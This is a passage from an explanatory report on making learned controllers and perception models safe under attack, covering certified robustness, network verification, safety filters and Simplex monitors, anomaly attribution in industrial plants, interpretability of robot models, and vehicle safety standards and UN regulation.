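| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt beat the best earlier network of its kind by 8 percentage points on ImageNet at a limit of 1.0. It still certifies fewer images at that limit than smoothing did in 2019, but its guarantee does not require sampling.

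All these limits are small. A total change of 1.0, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture 224 pixels square, shifts each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. An attack that shifts every value by 8 steps makes a total change of about 12. Turning 1,000 black pixels white makes a total change of about 55, so none of these certificates covers a sticker on a road sign.

### Covering a patch with masks

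*PatchCleanser* (2021) offers a guarantee against adversarial patches. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a 32×32-pixel patch on a 224×224-pixel image, 36 overlapping masks of 64×64 pixels are enough.

The program classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer. If they don't, then for each minority answer, it adds every possible second mask to the masked image that produced it. It accepts the minority answer only if it gets the same answer for all the double-masked images.

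Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and mask 5 covers the patch. The classifier outputs "stop" under mask 5 and still does whichever second mask the program adds, so the program accepts "stop". The patch is still visible under mask 9, and the classifier might output "yield". But the output changes to "stop" when the program adds mask 5, so the program rejects "yield".

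This argument requires the model to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. A tester can check this in advance, which takes 666 runs per image for 36 masks. The tester doesn't need to simulate attacks, because the condition covers every pattern an attacker could print. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that raising certified accuracy therefore amounts to training the model to classify double-masked images correctly.

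*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the best certified patch defence for images with a single label. PatchCleanser requires a lot of computation: even an unaltered image takes 36 model runs, or 1,080 per second for a camera recording 30 frames per second. Using fewer masks would be faster, but *PatchCURE* (2023) found that this lowers both ordinary and certified accuracy. Defending against two patches is much harder than defending against one, because it requires a mask for every pair of positions, 666 in all, and checking all pairs of those masks takes about 222,000 runs.

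The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size. The printed shirts and trousers that defeated nine other defences cover most of a person, so a mask large enough to cover them would hide the person too.

### Bounds on a network's outputs

Verification starts with a trained network and a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below that value". The simplest method passes ranges through the network one layer at a time.

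A hypothetical network has two neurons. Its input x is a car's offset from the lane centre, which ranges from −1 to 1 metre. One neuron calculates max(0, x), the other calculates max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that y is always below 1.5.

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. This range includes values that would require x to be positive and negative at once. Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0 to 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds for x between 0 and 1, which proves the property for the whole range.

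Splitting can take a very long time because each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Modern tools therefore calculate tighter bounds with linear functions, discard large groups of combinations at once, and split only where the bounds are too loose.

The field's best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample,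 an input for which the network violates the property, in 47.

The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector | 66 | 0 | 6 |
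| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Network that predicts power flows in a grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size is no longer the main obstacle, although some cases for the largest network change only one pixel. The traffic-sign classifiers are far smaller, with at most 1.8 million parameters, yet no tool proved any of their properties. In most cases the property is false, because the winner found an altered sign that the network misclassified. A faster verifier would not help in those cases; the engineers would have to train a more robust network.

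However, training a network so that its robustness can be proved reduces its accuracy. One set of CIFAR-10 models in the competition came from a training method designed to allow such proofs. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the best of them has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and classifies 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The leading adversarially trained model, which has no proof of robustness, scores 73.7% under attack at the same limit and 93.7% on unaltered images. With changes of up to 2/255, the best certified accuracy is 66.0%.

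### Errors in the proofs themselves

Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. The judges marked 94 of the fourth-place tool's answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one of the winner's. They marked none of the answers from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Judges can check a claimed counterexample by running it through the network, but a false proof is harder to catch. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, while the winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample that contradicted ACT's results, but the designers of this task had removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers. In the long term, the organizers aim to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

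Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. An output very close to the limit might therefore satisfy the property in the proof but violate it on the car's processor. Engineers can leave a margin for rounding errors, provided they know how large those errors can be.

### Following the system through time

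Reachability analysis calculates where a machine could be over time, which a proof about one output does not cover. It starts with a set of possible states, calculates every command the controller could give, applies the equations of motion to get the next set of states, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period analyzed. Two tools in the competition, CORA and NNV, can do this for learned controllers, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance.

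Small inaccuracies in the calculated range accumulate at each step. Suppose a car is 0.9 to 1.1 metres from the lane centre, and its controller should halve that offset at each step. A verifier has shown that the correction is always within 0.05 metres of the intended one, so the first correction is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. Subtracting this range from the original offset gives a new offset between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. But a larger offset also produces a larger correction, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. After another step, plain subtraction gives −0.1 to 0.6 metres, while the true range is 0.15 to 0.35. Within a few more steps, the calculated range would cover the whole lane. CORA and NNV avoid much of this growth by describing the states with geometric shapes that preserve the relation between offset and correction.

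Engineers can prove that a machine is stable without following every step of its motion. They look for a quantity that behaves like energy and prove that it always falls, so the machine must settle down. The competition included 80 checks of this kind on a learned controller for a drone moving in two dimensions. Two tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The controller has only 275 parameters, and a second trained network approximated the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

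### Barrier functions and shields

A control barrier function lets engineers restrict the next command without predicting the whole route. They define a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For every safe state there must be a command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary.

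For a computer that acts in steps, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, use the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1

If γ is 0.1 and a drone is 2 metres from a forbidden zone, the next command can bring it no closer than 1.8 metres, the one after that no closer than 1.62, and so on, so the drone never crosses the boundary. A safety filter checks each command from the main controller and replaces any that breaks the condition with the closest one that satisfies it. The main controller can be a neural network of any size, because the proof does not depend on it.

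A shield does a similar job for reinforcement learning, usually with a finite list of states and actions. Engineers mark the unsafe states, then mark every state from which the system can no longer avoid them, and repeat until they find no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, suppose a tank holds 10 units of water and has a pump that adds 2 per step and needs one extra step to stop. Starting the pump at level 7 would raise the level to 9 and then to 11, so the shield blocks it, even though level 7 is safe. The shield also works during training, so the program can try random actions without overflowing the tank.

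### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller in an emergency instead of correcting individual commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one to use.

Auto GCAS, which keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, works this way. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The unproven controller here is usually the pilot, but the same arrangement works for a neural network.

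In the original Simplex design, the safe controller keeps control once it has taken over, so a single alarm can end the mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the monitor return control to the neural network when the danger has passed, and retrains the network while the system runs. Its examples include a ground rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas.

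A simple controller may also be hard to find. For example, no single manoeuvre is always safe for a group of aircraft flying close together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) therefore proposes a monitor that checks a backup plan during operation. The monitor accepts a new command only if a safe plan would still be available afterwards. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

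*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible. That judgement fits the competition results, in which some cases remained undecided even for a simplified YOLO.

### A braking monitor and a false distance

Imagine a Simplex monitor for a car that drives at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle. If the brakes slow the car by 7 m/s², its stopping distance is

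v² / (2a) = 16.7² / 14 ≈ 20 metres

The monitor lets the learned controller drive while the gap is larger than this distance and otherwise brakes fully. If it checks the gap ten times per second, the distance must be 1.7 metres longer, because the car keeps moving between checks. The car always stops in time if the measurements are correct, the brakes work and the road is dry.

Now let an attacker make the measured gap too large by e metres, for instance by spoofing a sensor. The monitor brakes e metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

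√(2 · a · e)

An error of 5 metres gives a speed of √70, or 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h). An error of 20 metres or more means the car does not brake at all. In tests on OpenPilot's distance model, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.5 metres at short range. The proof about the monitor is still correct, but it concerns the measured gap.

An attacker can also make the gap look too small, causing the monitor to brake hard unnecessarily. The attacker can therefore use the safety mechanism to stop the car on a motorway.

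### Safety filters under attack

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in flight. Their drone patrolled a square route inside a safe area 6 metres wide, with an ordinary barrier-function filter switched on. The drone left the safe area when they falsified one of its position readings by fixing it at 2.5 metres, multiplying it by 0.25 or adding 1.5 metres to it. It stayed inside when they used random noise instead.

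Their secure filter uses two sets of position and velocity readings and assumes that at most one of the eight readings is false. It leaves out each reading in turn and checks whether the others fit the drone's recent commands and motion. Each combination that fits gives a possible position, and the filter permits only commands that are safe for all of them. The filter kept the drone inside the area under all four attacks.

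The added 1.5 metres was the hardest to deal with. A position that is always wrong by the same amount still changes at the right speed, so the filter cannot rule it out. The filter has to keep both possible positions inside the area, which probably explains why the drone stayed unusually far from the boundary on one side. When no command was safe for every possible position, the drone received a command to stop moving, which works for a drone that can hover but not for an aeroplane.

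The experiment was easier than a real attack because the researchers altered one copy of the true signal in software, so the other copy was always correct. Spoofed satellite signals could mislead two receivers on the same drone in the same way. The paper does not describe the main controller as a learned one, but the filter would work the same way with a learned controller.

More careful attackers would hide the false data. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) shows how small errors can move a system's estimated state away from the boundary of the safe region, so that the filter accepts unsafe commands without setting off a conventional alarm. The attacker must know the system's dynamics and the safe region. *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) removes this requirement. Its attacker designs the attack using a model built from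 the state estimator's inputs and outputs. The attack worked on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem. The earlier paper also proposes a detector for such errors, which worked in its own simple example.

### Proofs of the wrong property

A guarantee can also fail because the certified property leaves something out. Certificates for images guarantee only that the model's answer will not change, and on the road the correct answer is not available to check it against. A model that mistakes a picture of a pedestrian for a real one can therefore have a valid certificate for "pedestrian". Similarly, a "car" certificate could be valid for the flat road marking that detectors mistook for a car.

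Safety guarantees for whole machines also depend on their assumptions. The braking monitor is designed for a stationary obstacle and a deceleration of 7 m/s². On a wet road, where the car decelerates at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 35 metres, and a monitor set to brake at 20 metres would act too late. Engineers can assume a more slippery road in the calculation, but the car then has to leave larger gaps in all weather.

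### Margins, separate sensors and physical limits

The monitor can allow for perception errors if their maximum size is known. If the error is at most 5 metres, the monitor would brake at 25 metres instead of 20. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does the same for barrier functions by subtracting the largest possible effect of the error from h, and proves that the real system then stays safe.

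The hard part is finding a limit on perception error that also holds under attack. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) observes that earlier methods assume a fixed limit, and studies how to adapt to inputs unlike those in the training data. An attacker might still find an input that resembles the training data but causes a large error. A verifier could in principle prove a limit for a perception model, but today's proofs cover small changes to pixels, and a laser or a patch can cause large ones.

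With separate sensors, a guarantee doesn't require a limit on each sensor's error, which is why emergency braking with its own sensor worked so well despite false distances in the simulated OpenPilot tests. The guarantee then depends on how many sensors an attacker can reach. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) extends such guarantees to attacks so severe that the remaining data cannot identify the true state, and reduces the computation the guarantees require. It covers only linear systems, and cars and drones are only approximately linear.

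Controllers can also react cautiously to suspicious data without identifying an attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* proposes ignoring obstacles that appear only briefly, limiting sudden changes in braking, and slowing down when detections become unstable. Each of these measures has a drawback: for example, if a car travelling at 60 km/h waits half a second to confirm an obstacle, it uses up 8.3 of the 20 metres it needs to stop.

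Slowing down is the most useful of the three, because the stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. At 30 km/h the car needs 5 metres to stop instead of 20, and if it fails to brake, it hits the obstacle with a quarter of the energy. A speed limit in software still relies on a speed sensor, which an attacker could also spoof. Some physical safeguards need no sensor, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, or an overflow pipe that drains excess acid from a tank whatever level reading the anomaly detector receives.

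## Studies of interpretability

Interpretability researchers study why a network produces its output. A verifier can prove that the output stays below a limit without showing the reasons for it. To find these reasons, some researchers calculate explanations for finished models that people cannot read directly, while others build models simple enough to read.

### Attribution maps under a patch attack

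An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. One way to make a map is to cover part of an image, run the model again and record how far its confidence falls. Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes a classifier label it "speed limit" with 90% confidence. If covering the patch lowers that to 5%, and covering the word STOP lowers it only to 89%, the map is bright over the patch and dark over the word, so an engineer can see where the error comes from. Faster methods use the gradient, which attackers also use to design patches.

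A program could use such maps to detect attacks by raising an alarm whenever one small region determines the output. However, a small bright region is weak evidence of an attack, because the word STOP may also determine the output for a genuine sign. Maps would help even less against PHANTOM's flat road marking, because they would probably highlight the painted car just as they would a real one.

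An attacker who knows about the maps can design a patch that minimizes

J(output, target) + λ · (attribution on the patch)

The first term is small when the model outputs the attacker's chosen label, and the second when the map does not highlight the patch.

An explanation can also change while the output stays almost the same. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two values, max(a, b), with a = 1.00 and b = 0.99, a gradient method attributes the whole output to a. If b rises by 0.02, the method attributes everything to b, although the output has only risen from 1.00 to 1.01. Neural networks contain many such switches, so an input change too small to affect the label may still move the highlighted region of a saliency map to another object, leading an investigator who relied on the map to examine the wrong one.

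### Naming the sensor that an attacker changed

Industrial testbeds allow a cleaner test of attribution, because the researchers know which sensor or actuator the attacker altered. Many anomaly detectors raise an alarm when their total error in predicting the plant's readings is too large, but the alarm does not show the operator where to look. Earlier researchers suggested ranking components by the prediction error for each one, and one team reported that this worked for eight of ten attacks.

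*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested whether attribution methods can identify the component an attack altered, using 67 manipulations from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. At the first alarm, the component with the largest error was the altered one in only 8% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the detector. With neural detectors, the altered component ranked on average in the top 14% to 19%, or about seventh to tenth of 51 in SWaT. Three attribution methods more elaborate than ranking by error did worse.

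Timing caused much of the problem. The neural detectors use the last 50 readings of every component. If the alarm comes a few seconds after the attack begins, most of those readings are still normal. If it comes late, other parts of the plant have already reacted. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down the reverse-osmosis stage, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had drifted too. One detector caught 103 attacks, but only 10 of its first alarms came between 50 and 99 readings after the attack began, when attribution usually worked best.

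A method called LEMNA ranked the altered component in the top 8% to 11% when it used the 50 readings that began with the attack, compared with about 24% at the first alarm. An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so this approach is more useful for investigating archived data than for responding to an alarm. LEMNA did about as well on attacks that the detectors had missed. For use during an attack, the best option was a weighted average of three methods, calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

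Small changes were hard to attribute, as were changes to valves and pumps that are either on or off. Attackers could also weaken the explanation by altering several components at once, which moved LEMNA's average ranking from the top 7% to the top 25%.

Some attribution methods give misleading results because they test the detector on impossible plant states. Suppose a forged tank level gives an anomaly score of 10 while a pump is running. To measure the flow meter's contribution, a method might replace its reading with a typical value, which is zero because the pump is usually off. But zero flow with the pump running is also anomalous, so the score rises to 14, and the method gives the flow meter a contribution of −4 even though the attacker did not alter its reading.

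*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) takes the replacement from the three normal periods most similar to the current one. In the example, the pump was also running in those periods, so replacing the flow reading leaves the score at 10, while replacing the tank level might lower it to 1. On SWaT, the method's top three suggestions included 54% of the altered components on average, compared with 39% for the best earlier method and 5.5% for the widely used KernelSHAP. These figures average over whole attacks, so they are not directly comparable with Fung and colleagues' results at the first alarm.

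*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports an attribution accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 67.8% for the best earlier method. It also reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.837, an average that counts a correct first guess as 1, a correct second guess as 1/2, and so on. If the first guess were right in 94.3% of the same cases, that average would be at least 0.943, so the accuracy figure probably uses a looser criterion than a correct first guess.

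Other researchers use the structure of the plant. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that popular methods overlook interactions between sensors and actuators, and models those interactions directly. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) calculates attributions over a graph of the plant's dependencies, though engineers still need to know the control logic to tell cause from effect. *Transformer is All You Need* (2026) gives an encouraging result, but only from a single power-grid example, in which most of the attribution fell on the measuring unit under attack and little on a neighbouring one.

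### Controllers that people can read

A concept-based driving model first estimates named facts, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "light is red", and then chooses an action from those facts alone. After a bad decision, an engineer can check which fact was wrong. The model can't respond to anything missing from its list, such as a police officer's hand signal. The network that estimates the facts is still opaque, so if an adversarial patch made it output "light is green" at a red light, the engineer could see that this fact caused the wrong decision but not why the network got it wrong.

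A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres. Engineers can train one to imitate a neural controller. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 endpoints, which a person can check, but a tree with 15 levels can have 32,768.

Small decision trees are also imprecise. With brakes that slow a car by 7 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/14. A tree that divides speeds up to 20 metres per second into four equal bands has to use the stopping distance for the highest speed in each band. At 15.1 metres per second the car needs 16.3 metres to stop, but the tree would start braking 28.6 metres from an obstacle. With 16 bands, it would start braking at 18.9 metres. A programmatic controller, which consists of short readable code, can contain the formula itself.

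KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a neural detector that learns relationships only between physically connected components. It has fewer parameters than comparable detectors and finds attacks about as well.

Many industrial controllers follow short formulas, but the companies hired to protect them often cannot see the code because operators or vendors keep it secret. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav et al., 2025) uses symbolic regression to recover these formulas from a controller's inputs and outputs. A neural network proposes formulas, and the program rewards those that predict the outputs well and penalizes complicated ones. SRLR then raises an alarm when the controller stops following the recovered formula.

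In one test, the true formula was

y(t) = 0.8x(t) + 0.16x(t−1) + 0.032x(t−2)

Without the complexity penalty, SRLR returned a longer formula containing divisions, which scored 0.9966 out of 1 for fit. With the penalty, it found the right structure, with coefficients of 0.796, 0.165 and 0.031, and scored 0.9959. The wrong formula fitted slightly better, so a close fit does not prove that SRLR has found the real logic.

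The table compares SRLR's F1 scores with those of the best opaque model in each test.

| Test | SRLR | Best opaque model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT water testbed | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| Simulated grid controller, false commands | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Simulated grid controller, altered settings | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Simulated grid controller, repeatedly disabled | 0.982 | 0.973 |

SRLR's readability did not reduce its accuracy, although its advantage on the grid controller was small. Zhou and colleagues set each model's alarm threshold to the value that gave its best score on the test data, so all the scores would probably be lower in use. On SWaT, 98% of the readings that SRLR flagged were real attacks, but it missed 28% of attack readings.

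Training on SWaT took about four hours and produced 15 rules. One of them predicts that a pump is on when

x₁³x₃ − x₂x₅ + x₂ − 2x₄ ≥ 0

where the x's are current and delayed readings from chemical and flow sensors. The rule caught an attack that switched the pump off. But an engineer is unlikely to have written such a formula, so it may describe a pattern in the data and not the controller's actual logic. An operator can see that the pump broke the rule without understanding why the rule should hold.

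SRLR also relies on the sensor readings being true. If someone fakes a low tank level, the controller can keep filling the tank until it overflows while still following its formula. Eleven of SWaT's 36 attacks altered readings that had no fixed relation to an actuator. For these, Zhou and colleagues used simple limits instead, such as an alarm when a tank level leaves the range from 780 to 1,020. A false reading inside that range would not trigger the alarm.

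The method scales well when a large system consists of many small controllers. In a simulated grid with 79 voltage regulators, the recovered controller formulas had an average fit of 0.997. The method does not cover controllers with dozens of conditional branches.

### Internal features of robot models

Researchers cannot reduce a vision-language-action model to a short set of rules, so they study its internal activity. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's internal activity during one task and copied it into the same model during another. In simulation, the model π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%.

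On a real arm, the copied activity made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts with one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 when the researchers swapped the tasks. Random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 attempts. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 attempts, so the copied activity specified a place rather than an object. This may explain why such robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly, and suggests that engineers should vary object positions more in training.

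Information can be present in a model without affecting its behaviour. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the internal activity of each language-capable model. Yet π0.5 still performed the task in 29 of 30 attempts when the instruction was not to do it.

Grant and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that separate a model's activity into features that people can try to label. Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features represent the same concept. In another test, they replaced π0.5's activity with a reconstruction averaged over a series of actions. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, so an explanation that accounts for nearly all of a model's activity can still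 miss the part that controls the arm.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues increased the activity of neurons associated with particular words. Boosting "low" neurons made a real robot arm carry a toy closer to the table, and boosting "slow" neurons made the model plan smaller movements. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered model's actions, so it was not shown slowing down. Boosting "high" and "fast" neurons changed little. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar method. According to Grant and colleagues, this method changed how π0.5 gripped objects and which object it chose.

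These experiments show that changing internal features can change behaviour, but they did not test whether this helps against adversarial patches. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) comes closer to that question by tracing how two robot models process altered instructions, though its aim is diagnosis. A monitor might be able to detect a patch from unusual internal activity before the arm moves. Attackers who have the model's weights could use the same knowledge. For example, they could design a patch that produces internal activity resembling that of another task, which might let them steer the arm to a chosen place, a worse outcome than making it fail.

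Research on overlapping features links interpretability to robustness more directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the training data determine how a network arranges its features, and that this arrangement determines which attacks work. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar overlaps, which could explain why attacks transfer between them. The paper concludes that overlap is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, so removing it would not make a network safe. Since adversarial training reduced the overlap in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, robustness and interpretability may sometimes improve together.

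### Whether explanations help operators

An outside expert told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI could be "a key tool" for helping grid operators make decisions and protect power grids. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, reports a September 2023 trial in which five operators from a German coal-fired plant tried a dashboard with several kinds of explanation. The operators gave the highest rating to a chart of how much each sensor had contributed to an anomaly. They also agreed that AI should only alert them and never intervene by itself.

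The operators rated how helpful the chart seemed, not whether it led them to the right sensor. The chart adds up each sensor's reconstruction error, and a similar error ranking identified the wrong component in most of Fung and colleagues' tests. The chart may do better because ordinary faults may be easier to locate than attacks, and adding up errors over time may help.

Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners to rate hypothetical lists of possibly altered components on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of 20 components that omitted the altered one 10% of the time, roughly what the researchers' best method achieved, scored 3.1. A list of ten that omitted it 5% of the time scored 4.3. No list scored above 2.2 if it omitted the altered component about as often as simple error ranking does, and some respondents said that operators would be unlikely to trust a model that was often wrong.

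*Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports later interviews with 18 practitioners, who often found diagnosing alarms harder than detecting anomalies. AI-based detectors were not in common use, partly because practitioners had little trust in vendors' technology.

The evidence that interpretability helps is strongest for debugging, where engineers can test an explanation by changing the model or moving an object, as Grant and colleagues did. Results on archived plant data are promising for accident investigation, provided someone can estimate when the attack began. The evidence is weaker for real-time protection. SRLR provides some, because its rules are used to detect attacks, but most attribution methods help only after a detector has found the attack.

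A better user study would give operators the same alarms with a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, and measure how long they took to find the cause. Including wrong explanations matters because a convincing but mistaken chart could send a field operator to the wrong pump while a tank overflows.

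## Standards, regulation and official guidance

Before a learned component goes into a car, an aircraft or a power plant, standards committees and regulators have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough. They rely largely on expert judgement, because no experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Safety cases

Many newer rules call for a safety case. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. The developer splits one broad claim into smaller ones until tests, analysis or proofs can support each one.

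Suppose a carmaker claims that its driverless car stops at stop signs even when they have stickers on them. It could split this into three claims: the detector finds the altered sign, the tracker keeps track of it, and the car can still brake in time. To support the first, the carmaker might submit records of 200 drives past altered signs. A reviewer should ask who designed the stickers and which detector they were designed to fool. If the engineers copied them from published papers, the drives are weak evidence of how the car would handle an attacker who targets it specifically.

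*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, a 2026 paper on a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of UK airspace, describes a similar argument, called an assurance case. The developers used guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for the AI parts. They were not seeking certification, and the case was still unfinished.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Engineers have traditionally treated functional safety, which concerns equipment that malfunctions, as a separate field from cybersecurity, which concerns people who steal or alter information or block access to it. The main functional safety standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers design errors and random hardware faults. For random faults, it suggests a target of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at the strictest level.

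Random sensor errors and deliberate attacks need different calculations. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But an attacker who builds an object that misleads both sensors could make them miss it nearly every time.

Attacks that deceive a learned component fall between safety engineering and security engineering. When stickers hide a stop sign from a detector, the camera still records an accurate picture, the software runs as written, and nobody has broken into the car's computers. Safety engineers may therefore leave the problem to security engineers, who may regard it as poor model performance.

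### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate design rather than by faults, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Engineers look for hazardous situations, including previously unknown ones, and improve the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a sign misread because of dirt but arguably not one misread because of stickers designed to look like dirt.

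Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), a cybersecurity engineering standard, engineers list possible attacks, rate the harm and feasibility of each, and decide how to treat the risk. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. A printed patch would need far less equipment than the laser system that hid a pedestrian. The method can therefore cover attacks on learned models, but only if engineers list them. It does not specify how robust a detector must be.

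UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess each vehicle type, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. They must consider a list of threats that includes forged satellite-navigation messages and the use of a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor, so the regulation covers physical deception of sensors. The list does not include patterns that mislead vision models, but manufacturers must also consider other relevant threats.

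ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals most directly with learned components. It extends the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the model and its data, covering properties such as robustness, choose the numerical targets themselves, and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable.

### UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, published by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules consist of two texts with the same technical requirements. Countries that apply the first, UN Regulation 185, recognize one another's approvals. The second, a global technical regulation, takes effect in a country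 only when that country puts it into its own law. The United States has joined only the agreement behind the second, so the rules will apply to Waymo's cars there only if US regulators adopt them.

At a basic level, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, by preventing injuries and deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Manufacturers combine simulation, track tests, road tests and technical assessments to show this. A co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

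A competent driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so in principle the car should too. The manufacturer's duty to prove that it will depends on whether the attack counts as reasonably foreseeable. It is hard to deny that sticker attacks are foreseeable, since researchers have studied them since 2017, but the case is less clear for a laser that tracks a LiDAR. A guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November session covers how to structure safety cases and what evidence they need. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

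Cars must also record data around safety-related events. This could help investigators recognize attacks, but only if the recordings include enough sensor data to replay what the model received.

OICA, the international carmakers' association, welcomed the rules. The FIA (2026), which represents motoring clubs, was more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, it called the rules the start of an evolving framework and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

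### Aviation

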